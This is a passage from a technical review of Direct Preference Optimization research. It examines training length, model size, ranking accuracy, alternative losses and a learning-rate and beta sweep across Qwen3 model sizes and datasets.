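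More passes can help when there are few pairs. Chittepu and colleagues also tested their new method, DPO-PoP, on 7,500 preference pairs. It trains on comparisons between two preference pairs and pushes βΔ for the pair with the stronger preference above βΔ for the other. The same 7,500 pairs can produce many such comparisons. If there are k times as many comparisons as pairs, each pair is the stronger one k times on average, so k is similar to a number of epochs. The table shows DPO-PoP's win rates against plain DPO trained on the same pairs, when the pairs in each comparison were matched at random.

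| k | Updates | Win rate | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 57% | 67% |
| 2 | 234 | 71% | 66% |
| 4 | 469 | 77% | 66% |
| 8 | 938 | 77% | 65% |
| 16 | 1,875 | 72% | 66% |

The win rate rose until k was between 4 and 8, then fell, while ranking accuracy hardly changed. The best number of passes depends on the size of the dataset, so a rule such as "one epoch is enough" that works for 60,000 pairs may not work for 7,500. The DPO baseline probably had only about 117 updates, so much of the 77 percent may be due to stopping the baseline too early.

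In another study, the scores nearly levelled off without falling. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, taught chatbots to avoid a topic named in their instructions. They trained OpenHermes 7B with DPO at a beta of 0.5 and measured how often it succeeded on validation conversations:

| Epochs | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% |
| 1 | 80.2% |
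| 2 | 81.2% |
| 3 | 82.8% |

The first epoch added 14.6 points, and the next two added 2.6 together. Castricato and colleagues suggested that the high beta might explain the smaller later gains. This is plausible, because at beta 0.5 a pair with a margin of 10 nats has about 1 percent of its initial weight in the gradient, compared with 54 percent at beta 0.1. But they report no run at another beta, so the explanation is untested. They kept the one-epoch model because they wanted the chatbot to change as little as possible in other respects.

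The task or the evaluation could also have caused the plateau. On the separate test set, GPT-4 mentioned the forbidden topic 13 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the trained 7B model and 15 percent for a 13B version. There may have been little room left to improve, especially because some users in these conversations ask about the topic directly. The labels also had errors. GPT-4, which was also the judge, agreed with one human annotator on 98.5 percent of answers and with the other on 94.5 percent. Training for three epochs at a beta of 0.1 would test the original suggestion, and a clear rise above 82.8 percent would show that the configuration had limited the model.

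### What model size shows about capacity

In Rafailov and colleagues' sweep of Pythia models, the 1B model reached a much higher KL than the larger models under the same settings, had lower win rates and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both did far better, and the 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimization than the 2.8B model.

All three sizes used the same pairs, losses and betas, so the data alone can't explain the 1B model's low scores. Comparing the models across seven betas and several checkpoints is also fairer than comparing them at a single setting, because each model is more likely to be measured near its peak. The results are therefore reasonable evidence of a limit in the smaller model.

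The 1B model's result is weaker evidence that it lacked the capacity to learn from the preference pairs. A 1B model probably writes worse summaries than a 6.9B model even before preference training, and the final win rate includes that initial gap. Each model's gain over its supervised starting point would be a better measure. The shared learning rate of 5e-7 may also have suited the larger models better. A rate that was too high for the 1B model could explain its high KL and early decline, and a sweep of lower rates would test this.

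Limited capacity might still explain why the small model changed so much and improved so little. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well an answer's length alone predicted how much training had raised its log-probability. Length was a much better predictor in the 1B model than in the larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features of the data, such as length, and applies them where they don't help. But length can't be the whole cause of over-optimization, because win rates in the 2.8B runs still rose and then fell when they added a length penalty.

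Larger models can also have this problem. Barla and colleagues saw DPO decline in models with at least 7 billion parameters, though they trained them for several epochs at a learning rate twenty times higher than in the Pythia runs.

### How far a given number of comparisons can take a model

More preference pairs might let a model move further before it starts to get worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of KL should grow with the number of comparisons. In their theory, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_q, and the average gain in quality can be no larger than

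σ_q × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL from the reference model in nats per answer, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt.

One term in the minimum is σ_q√(2K), which limits the gain because a model that stays close to the reference can't favour the best answers very strongly. The other term comes from the number of relevant answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The model can't reliably do better than the best of those, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ_q√(2 log n) above the mean.

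If p is 0.01 and there are 92,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 7.5, so a KL beyond 7.5 nats can't increase the largest possible gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that threshold to 9.8 nats, but would increase the largest possible gain by only 14 percent. A developer who doubled a dataset and saw almost no improvement could therefore still be limited by data.

The theory agreed well with experiments that used a 70B reward model in place of human judges. Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on up to 300,000 of its judgments, then used them to select or reweight a language model's answers. The predicted growth with √(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results and fitted better than growth with M or √M. But none of these experiments used DPO training, so the result may not carry over to direct alignment.

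The KL values probably don't carry over directly. Kruzhilov's better UltraFeedback run had a KL of 0.28 nats per token, or 84 nats for a 300-token answer. That is far above the range in the example, yet the model did well on AlpacaEval 2. DPO can change the wording of answers in many ways that don't affect their quality, and each change adds to the KL.

Chittepu and colleagues' experiments give more direct evidence of a data limit. DPO-PoP with random matching reached a ranking accuracy of 71.1 percent when trained on 120,000 comparisons built from 60,000 preference pairs, but only 66 percent when the same number of comparisons came from 7,500 pairs. The beta, learning rate and number of updates were the same, so the 5-point gap comes from having fewer distinct pairs and repeating each one more often.

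Rafailov and colleagues used all 92,000 summary pairs in every Pythia run, so their sweep can't show whether more data would have moved the peak. Repeating the sweep with a quarter of the pairs, at several betas and with the same number of updates, would test this. If the amount of data was the limit, the peak should be lower and come at a smaller KL with fewer pairs.

A better method may help even when data really is scarce. Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to the existing pairs that most resembled the language model's current answers. This produced better final models on summarization and chat tasks without any new answers or labels, so the original pairs contained useful information that the standard method had not extracted.

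## Ranking accuracy that stays low in tuned models

DPO raises chosen answers relative to rejected ones, but it often leaves the rejected answer more probable. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that four well-known models gave the chosen answer the higher probability in only 40 to 42 percent of pairs. They traced the problem to the DPO objective, which can fail to correct the ranking even with perfect training. Their formulas show when this happens, but their experiments provide less evidence about whether other settings would have helped.

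### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin Δ, so it measures only the change from the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −40. The rejected answer leads by 20 nats, which is the reference error c. Training then moves these log-probabilities to −62 and −50. The margin Δ is −2 + 10 = 8 nats, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But the rejected answer still leads by 12 nats, so the pair is wrong for ranking accuracy. The ranking becomes correct only when Δ reaches c.

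Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because a model generates answers from its own probabilities, not from how far those probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

The released models were tested on the AlpacaFarm validation set, which records four raters' votes for each pair. The idealized ranking accuracies estimate what perfect training would achieve.

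| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealized, median | Accuracy per token | Idealized per token, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Length probably explains why the scores are below 50 percent. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, and raters often prefer longer answers. When Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the answer's length, the scores rose to 53 or 54 percent, only slightly better than guessing.

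DPO hardly changed the models' ranking accuracy. Zephyr went from 41.5 to 42.1 percent, and Tulu 2 went from 41.9 to 42.1 percent.

### What perfect training would achieve

Suppose a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer. The average DPO loss for the pair is then

−α log σ(βΔ) − (1 − α) log σ(−βΔ)

The best margin follows in three steps:

1. The derivative with respect to Δ is β(σ(βΔ) − α), which is zero when σ(βΔ) = α.
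2. Solving for the margin gives Δ = (1/β) log(α/(1 − α)).
3. The margin is the change in the log of the probability ratio between the two answers, so taking exponentials gives

π*(chosen) / π*(rejected) = [π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)] × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

Here π* is the ideal model. If 80 percent of raters prefer the chosen answer, α/(1 − α) is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. At beta 0.1, perfect training shifts the log-ratio by 13.9 nats. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by 20 nats, the trained model still favors it by 6.1 nats. At beta 0.05, the shift is 27.7 nats, so the trained model favors the chosen answer by 7.7 nats.

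This is an objective limit. No learning rate or number of epochs can correct the pair at beta 0.1 without overshooting the minimum of the loss, but any beta below 0.069 moves the minimum far enough. A developer who swept only the learning rate would see a ceiling that a beta sweep could remove. (If all raters agree, α is 1 and the ideal margin is infinite, as with the fixed labels discussed earlier.)

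IPO has such a limit even with fixed labels, because its loss has a finite target. With a target of 50 nats, for example, a perfectly trained model still misranks every pair that the reference model misranks by more than 50 nats.

Chen and colleagues calculated idealized accuracy by applying the formula to every pair and counting the correct rankings. They tried betas of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 rather than each model's own training beta, and reported the lowest, median and highest results. They treated a unanimous vote as 99.9 percent agreement to keep the ratio finite.

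Some of these idealized values look too high. The shift shrinks as beta grows, so the lowest accuracy should come from beta 10. At that beta, even a unanimous vote only doubles the probability ratio. Zephyr's supervised model ranked only 41.5 percent of pairs correctly, yet its lowest idealized value is 90 percent. To reach that value, the supervised model would have to favor the rejected answer by less than a factor of two in nearly half of all pairs, which is implausible for answers of many tokens. The per-token values have a different problem, because they add a shift derived for whole answers to a per-token average.

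The gap for Zephyr is probably still large. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the official Zephyr beta as 0.01. At that value, the ideal shift is 110 nats for a three-to-one vote and about 690 nats for a unanimous one, enough to correct most ordinary errors. But Zephyr probably hadn't trained on the AlpacaFarm pairs, so its low score could also come from a failure to generalize. Testing the objective requires pairs from the training set.

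### The loss needed to flip a pair

Chen and colleagues also worked out how far the loss on a pair has to fall before the ranking becomes correct. The margin has to reach c, so the loss has to be at or below

log(1 + e^(−βc))

The table gives this threshold for several reference errors. It also shows how much of its initial gradient weight the pair still has when it flips.

| Reference error | Loss needed, beta 0.1 | Weight left, beta 0.1 | Loss needed, beta 0.01 | Weight left, beta 0.01 |
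|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 0.31 | 54% | 0.64 | 95% |
| 20 nats | 0.13 | 24% | 0.60 | 90% |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 1.3% | 0.47 | 76% |

At beta 0.1, the loss on a pair can fall from 0.693 to 0.05 before the model corrects a 50-nat ranking error. With a lower beta, the loss doesn't have to fall as far to correct the ranking, but the model still has to move the pair by 50 nats. The advantage of the lower beta is that the pair keeps most of its gradient weight until then.

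Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the same condition for when the ideal model keeps the wrong ranking in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They note that in reinforcement learning, keeping the wrong ranking can be the correct trade-off between reward and drift. DPO with fixed labels always pushes the margin up, but the push may fade before the ranking flips.

In the single-pair model from the previous section, with plain SGD at beta 0.1, correcting a 50-nat error takes about 56 times as many steps as correcting a 10-nat error. If every step reduced the error by the same amount, it would take only five times as many. For fixed labels, low ranking accuracy is therefore partly due to training length and is not a strict limit of the objective.

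Fading gradients don't explain the hardest pairs. Chen and colleagues give three hand-picked examples from HH-RLHF, with reference errors of 419 to 458 nats. After training, the pairs' losses averaged 0.95, 2.2 and 3.05 over three seeds, all above the starting value of 0.693. For each pair, the rejected answer must have moved further ahead in at least one seed. When that happens, the pair's margin is negative and it has more weight in the gradient than it had at the start, so updates for other pairs probably outweighed its own. Three hand-picked examples aren't enough to tell how common this is.

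### How often training flipped rankings

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three seeds each, and tracked the rankings of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, fewer than 10 percent of the initially misranked pairs had flipped by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen steadily until then, mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

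Many more pairs flipped to the correct ranking later, but only long after the validation loss had started to rise. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why the model ranked those pairs incorrectly at the end of the first epoch, although it may have memorized them later.

The search for good settings was much wider for the two smaller models:

| | GPT-2 | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
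| Learning rates | 5e-7, 1e-6, 5e-6, 1e-5 | 5e-7, 1e-6, 5e-6, 1e-5 | 1e-7, 1e-6 |
| Betas | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 | 0.1 |
| Batch sizes | 32, 64, 128 | 32, 64 | 32, 64 |
| Possible combinations | 48 | 32 | 4 |
| Epochs | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues tuned each model on one seed, using half of the test set for validation, and reused the best settings for the other seeds. When they analysed a single checkpoint, they took the one with the lowest validation loss, which usually came at the end of the first epoch. They don't say which measure they used to choose between settings. If it was also validation loss, the choice of beta is doubtful, because losses at different betas aren't comparable.

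They also don't report ranking accuracy for each combination. The search therefore shows that conventional tuning can produce a model with low ranking accuracy, but not that accuracy was low throughout the grid. For example, a Pythia run with a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 1e-5 might have flipped far more pairs but not been selected because its validation loss was higher.

The search tried four learning rates over a twentyfold range for both GPT-2 and Pythia, which makes a badly chosen rate less likely to be the cause of their low ranking accuracy. The evidence is much weaker for Llama 2, which had only two rates and a single epoch. Llama 2 also had only one beta, so its runs can't test the prediction that a lower beta would correct more pairs. Reporting ranking accuracy for all 32 Pythia combinations after every epoch would show how much the ceiling depends on the configuration.

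The evidence for an objective limit therefore comes mainly from the formula, which gives a finite limit only when raters disagree. HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so it can't show disagreement about the same pair. Conflicting labels on similar pairs could have much the same effect, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often these occur.

### Changing the loss or the model

If the objective causes the low accuracy, changing the objective should improve it. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) starts from SimPO and replaces its fixed margin with one that is larger for pairs the model ranks badly. The extra margin is zero for pairs that score above their batch average. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Llama 3 8B reached 64.7 percent accuracy with DPO, 77.3 with AMaPO and 78.1 with SimPO.

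Some of this gain may come from how accuracy is measured. AMaPO and SimPO divide log-probabilities by length, and Deng and colleagues define accuracy through each method's own transformed log-probabilities. They argue that the transformation doesn't change which answer ranks higher, but dividing by length can reverse the order when the answers differ in length. DPO's transformation only multiplies the log-probabilities by beta, which preserves their order, so by this definition its 64.7 percent is an ordinary ranking accuracy. That is well above the 40 to 42 percent that Chen and colleagues found, but it comes from a different dataset.

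Deng and colleagues also tested the models on RM-Bench, which measures whether a model ranks the better answer higher when style is misleading. AMaPO raised average accuracy from 54.6 to 58.6 percent. On the hard cases, where the better answer has the worse style, accuracy rose from 15.0 to 25.4 percent. The choice of loss therefore affects ranking accuracy, but the models trained with AMaPO still get about three quarters of the hard cases wrong.

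AMaPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.4 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for DPO. Tuning may explain part of that lead. Deng and colleagues say they tuned the baselines thoroughly, but their win rates for DPO, IPO and SimPO match to the decimal those in Meng and colleagues' 2024 paper, whose search probably missed the best betas for DPO and IPO.

Yang and colleagues make a related change by subtracting an extra margin from βΔ, so a pair needs a larger shift before its loss becomes small. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.1 to 26.6 percent and the ArenaHard score from 28.9 to 32.6. The gains are modest, and win rates don't measure whether the new loss corrected more rankings.

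The idealized optimum also requires that a model can adjust the probability of every answer freely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example of what can happen when it can't. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single parameter θ. The answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability necessarily lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward.

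The outcome depends on which pairs the data contain:

| Comparisons of answers 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 1 | Probabilities after DPO | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

Equal probabilities would give an average reward of 1. In the unbalanced case, most comparisons involve answers 1 and 3, so the model raises the probability of answer 1, and the best answer becomes the least likely. With balanced data, the same model and loss rank the best answer first. Low ranking accuracy can therefore come from limited model capacity combined with uneven data, even if training minimizes the loss perfectly. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise separates the limits of what a model can represent from the properties of the logistic loss.

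A language model has billions of parameters, but its answers depend on the same ones, so a milder version of this conflict is plausible. The late flips in the Pythia run suggest that the conflict wasn't the main obstacle to ranking the training pairs correctly.

### Whether ranking accuracy is the right target

A model can rank the answers in a dataset well and still write poor answers of its own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They study ranking accuracy because it motivated many preference-learning methods.

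In one of their hard pairs, a user has finished asking about VPN services. The chosen answer is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher. To correct the ranking, the model would have to make that exact paragraph more likely than a stock phrase. It could give much better advice in other words and still rank the pair incorrectly.

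Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate during one epoch of Pythia training, using 500 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge. Both rose at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. The fall in win rate resembles the decline Rafailov and colleagues found in their Pythia runs.

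They then changed how strongly the reference model affects the loss by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 2, where 1 gives ordinary DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction with factors of 1.25 or more, but could diverge with a weaker reference term. A developer who tuned beta or training length by ranking accuracy could therefore choose a value well past the one with the best win rate.

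Zhang and Ranganath (2025), who both worked on the ranking study, make a more general objection in *Preference learning made easy*. They argue that an evaluation should score an answer higher when judges are more likely to prefer it, and weight each answer by how often the model writes it. They prove that only win rate and close variants of it meet both conditions. Ranking accuracy fails the second because it counts every pair in the dataset equally, including pairs whose answers the model would almost never write.

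The proof concerns how to judge the answers a model generates, so ranking accuracy can still be useful for other purposes. Chen and colleagues mention models that judge other models' answers or give feedback for their own training, where poor rankings could reinforce themselves.

Zhang and Ranganath also compared the win rates that theory predicts with those that trained models reached. DPO came close to the prediction when regularization towards the reference model was strong (high beta) but fell short when it was weak (low beta). Lowering beta may therefore remove a limit that the training objective sets in theory without producing the better model that theory predicts.

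Liu and colleagues tested directly whether concentrating on misranked pairs improves answers. Their loss, FocalPO, slightly reduces the weight of misranked pairs by multiplying the DPO loss by p^0.05, where p is σ(βΔ). It raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 48.2 to 54.7 percent. A version that gave misranked pairs more weight, using a factor of 1 − p, did worse than DPO.

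This suggests that correcting more rankings doesn't lead to better answers, but the two versions differ in strength as well as direction. For a pair with p = 0.5, the first factor is 0.97 and the second is 0.5. Liu and colleagues also define misranked pairs by the sign of Δ, so a pair with a 50-nat reference error counts as correct once training has moved it one nat in the right direction. A fairer test would use factors of similar strength and define misranked pairs by the model's own probabilities.

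## Learning rate and beta on a dense grid across five model sizes

Mahadik and colleagues published the scores of every run in their sweep, unlike Chen and colleagues in their ranking study. The sweep's results show how much the settings matter, which measurements can be used to pick good settings, and whether those settings also work for another model or dataset.

The experiments used five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After supervised training, each model was trained for one pass over about 259,000 preference pairs from the public Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset. The runs used AdamW and batches of 128 pairs, for about 2,031 updates per run.

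All five sizes share a grid of nine settings that combines learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Mahadik and colleagues then extended the grid at each size where the results looked promising, bringing the total to 70 runs. They trained another 27 models from Llama and 45 on UltraFeedback. Training and evaluation took about 11,849 GPU-hours, more than a quarter of it for evaluation.

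The models were tested on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks scored by a judge model: AlpacaEval 2, ArenaHard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating. The other seven are static benchmarks, which are scored automatically and cover science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. Two judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, scored the chat answers separately. The chat results below use the Qwen judge unless they compare the two.

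### Normalized regret

The benchmarks use different scales, so Mahadik and colleagues first standardized each score by subtracting the benchmark's average over all settings and dividing by its standard deviation. They then averaged the standardized scores for each setting. The regret of a setting is

regret = (best average − this average) / (best average − worst average)

Here is an example with invented scores for three settings:

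| Setting | Accuracy | Elo | Standardized accuracy | Standardized Elo | Average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 900 | −1.22 | −1.37 | −1.30 | 1 |
| B | 62 | 1,020 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| C | 64 | 990 | 1.22 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0 |

The best setting always has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1, however close their scores are. If A, B and C had differed by a hundredth as much on both benchmarks, their regrets would be the same. Regret measures where a setting falls between the best and the worst, but we need the original scores to know whether the difference matters.

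### The stakes at 4B

At 4B, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart. An Elo lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the best model should beat the worst in 84.5 percent of comparisons. DPO gained 176 points over the supervised starting model, which corresponds to a 73.3 percent chance of beating it.

The worst settings produced models that scored below the starting model. If the best setting gained 176 points, the model trained with the worst setting was about 119 points below the starting model and would win only a third of comparisons against it.

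The ratings come from a judge model, so they contain errors. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that produced the ratings. Across 20 models, its judge-based ratings differed from human-based ratings by 54 points on average. That is far less than 295 points, and models trained from the same starting point probably share some of the error.

Preference training with the worst settings degraded the model because of the configuration, since the better runs used the same model, loss function and pairs. A developer who had tried only one of the worst settings might have blamed DPO or the data.

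The same mistake would be easy to make with the results of Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback at five betas and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the supervised model scored 6.8 percent:

| Beta | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 19.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

DPO looks useless at beta 0.8 and gains only about 2 points at the usual 0.1. It scored best, at 19.2 percent, with the lowest beta tested, so a lower beta may do better. Qu and colleagues propose adjusting beta during training, which scored 22.7 percent, but DPO with a beta of 0.005 might have closed some of that gap.

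### Validation loss as a selection signal

In the main sweep, choosing the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs gave a mean regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. A random choice would average 0.5 if scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst, so choosing by loss was no better than choosing at random. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

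Across all sizes, the rank correlation between low validation loss and good benchmark scores was also weak, at 0.10 for static benchmarks and 0.18 for chat. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the settings in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Comparing learning rates only within each beta still gave correlations with the overall score ranging from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. These numbers are rough because each beta had only a few learning rates. Mahadik and colleagues also tried reward accuracy on the training pairs, which doesn't change when the margin is multiplied by beta. It ranked the learning rates almost perfectly at 0.6B and 1.7B, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but was of little use at 4B and above, where the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

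Validation loss did better in a preliminary search over a wider range, with betas up to 1. A search algorithm chose 20 settings per size and tried to minimize the loss. The lowest-loss setting had a mean regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. It was the best setting for static benchmarks at 4B and 14B, but only 16th of 18 for chat at 1.7B. A wide range probably includes more very bad settings, and the loss may help to avoid those even if it can't put the good ones in order. (These runs started from different supervised models, so their regrets aren't directly comparable with those of the main sweep.)

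### Agreement between benchmarks and between judges

The settings ranked similarly across chat benchmarks, but mostly not across static benchmarks. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks in each group, and the correlation between the two judges' overall chat rankings on the shared grid.

| Size | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
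| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

Low agreement among static benchmarks is partly expected because they test different abilities. A setting that helps with mathematics may hurt common-sense reasoning, so a developer who tunes on one static benchmark may pick a poor setting for the others.

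The chat benchmarks agree, so the choice among them matters less, but they may all misjudge quality in the same way, for example by favouring long answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that standard DPO nearly doubled the length of a model's answers within the first tenth of an epoch.

One result with Llama 3.1 8B fits this concern. ArenaHard, MT-Bench and Elo agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.92, but each correlated negatively with AlpacaEval 2. Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is how AlpacaEval 2 reads the judge's preference from a single token. Its scores are also the only ones corrected for length, so longer answers could explain the disagreement too. Comparing the average answer length at each setting would help to decide between these explanations.

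The two judges disagreed at 0.6B, where their rankings of the nine settings had a correlation of −0.27. Unrelated rankings of nine settings would have a correlation of 0 with a standard error of about 0.35, so this result is consistent with no relationship. On Elo alone the correlation was −0.73, and the judges' top five settings had only one in common. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's answers may have been too similar to tell apart. The choice of judge can matter for larger models too. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes a leaderboard where changing the judge shifted the win rates by far more than their reported uncertainty.

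### Transfer between model sizes

Tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a large one would save a lot of compute, but it was unreliable here. These are the best settings at each size, given as learning rate and beta:

| Size | All eleven benchmarks | Chat | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6, 0.01 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
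| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 |

On all eleven benchmarks, the best learning rate doubles between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, then falls by a factor of 20 from 1.7B to 14B. On static benchmarks alone, the best rate shows little sign of falling, and at 8B it is ten times the best rate for chat.

The chat rankings of the nine shared settings fall into two groups by model size. The 0.6B and 1.7B rankings have a correlation of 0.70, and the three larger models have correlations of 0.48 to 0.82 with one another. All six correlations between a small model and a larger one are negative, from −0.72 to −0.13, so settings that ranked high for the small models tended to rank low for the larger ones.

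Some of those six correlations are within one standard error of zero, and the 0.6B ranking depends on the judge. The reversal is more convincing for the 1.7B model, where the judges agreed. It also appeared when Mahadik and colleagues used all eleven benchmarks, seven of which don't need a judge.

The difference in size between two models did not reliably predict whether a setting would transfer. On the shared grid, the best overall setting for both 0.6B and 1.7B was a learning rate of 4e-6 with a beta of 0.01. This setting was nearly the worst of the nine at 4B, with a regret of 0.997, but its regret at 8B was only 0.287.

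Choosing a learning rate across model sizes seems to be easier in supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best LoRA learning rate stayed at about 1e-3 from 0.6B to 32B in two model families. Mahadik and colleagues used DPO and compared settings by benchmark scores, while the LoRA study used supervised training and compared them by loss, so we can't tell which difference explains the contrasting results.

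An established method for pretraining is to tune the learning rate on a narrow model and transfer it to a wider one. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, point out that this doesn't work after pretraining, because an existing model's width is fixed. They instead tune the rate on the same model while training only its last layer block, then scale it down for the full run. They divide it by the number of blocks if the weights are kept in 32-bit precision, or by the square root of that number if updates go directly into 16-bit weights, where rounding removes many small changes. For a model with 16 blocks, a best last-block rate of 1.6e-5 becomes 1e-6 in the first case and 4e-6 in the second.

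The two rules roughly matched the best learning rates in DPO runs on a 1B and a 7B model. The runs also show that a published learning rate may fail on the same model and data if the numerical precision differs. However, for their main DPO results, Chen, Villar and Hayou chose the rate with the lowest training loss, which could still be a poor rate for chat.

### Transfer between datasets

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the shared grid on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from the same supervised models. They then took the best overall setting from each dataset and calculated its regret on the other:

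| Size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other. A developer who reused the best Dolci setting on UltraFeedback could easily conclude that UltraFeedback was poor data.

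Training length, as well as the content of the pairs, may explain why the 8B and 14B winners have a higher learning rate on UltraFeedback than on Dolci. An epoch is about 469 updates on UltraFeedback and 2,031 on Dolci. Under AdamW, the learning rate times the number of updates roughly limits how far a weight can move. For these winners, that product is nearly the same on both datasets, at 0.0020 on Dolci (1e-6 × 2,031) and 0.0019 on UltraFeedback (4e-6 × 469), so the higher learning rate may simply make up for the shorter run. Training on 60,000 randomly chosen Dolci pairs would separate the two explanations.

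### What partial runs predict

A cheaper way to choose settings is to start several runs on the target model and compare them early. After 600 updates, about 30 percent of a Dolci run, the ranking on all eleven benchmarks already resembled the final one:

| Size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with final ranking | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

At 4B, the setting that led after 600 updates also finished best, whereas reusing the 1.7B model's setting would have been close to the worst choice. On UltraFeedback, chat rankings after about 30 percent of training correlated with the final rankings at 0.65 to 0.85.

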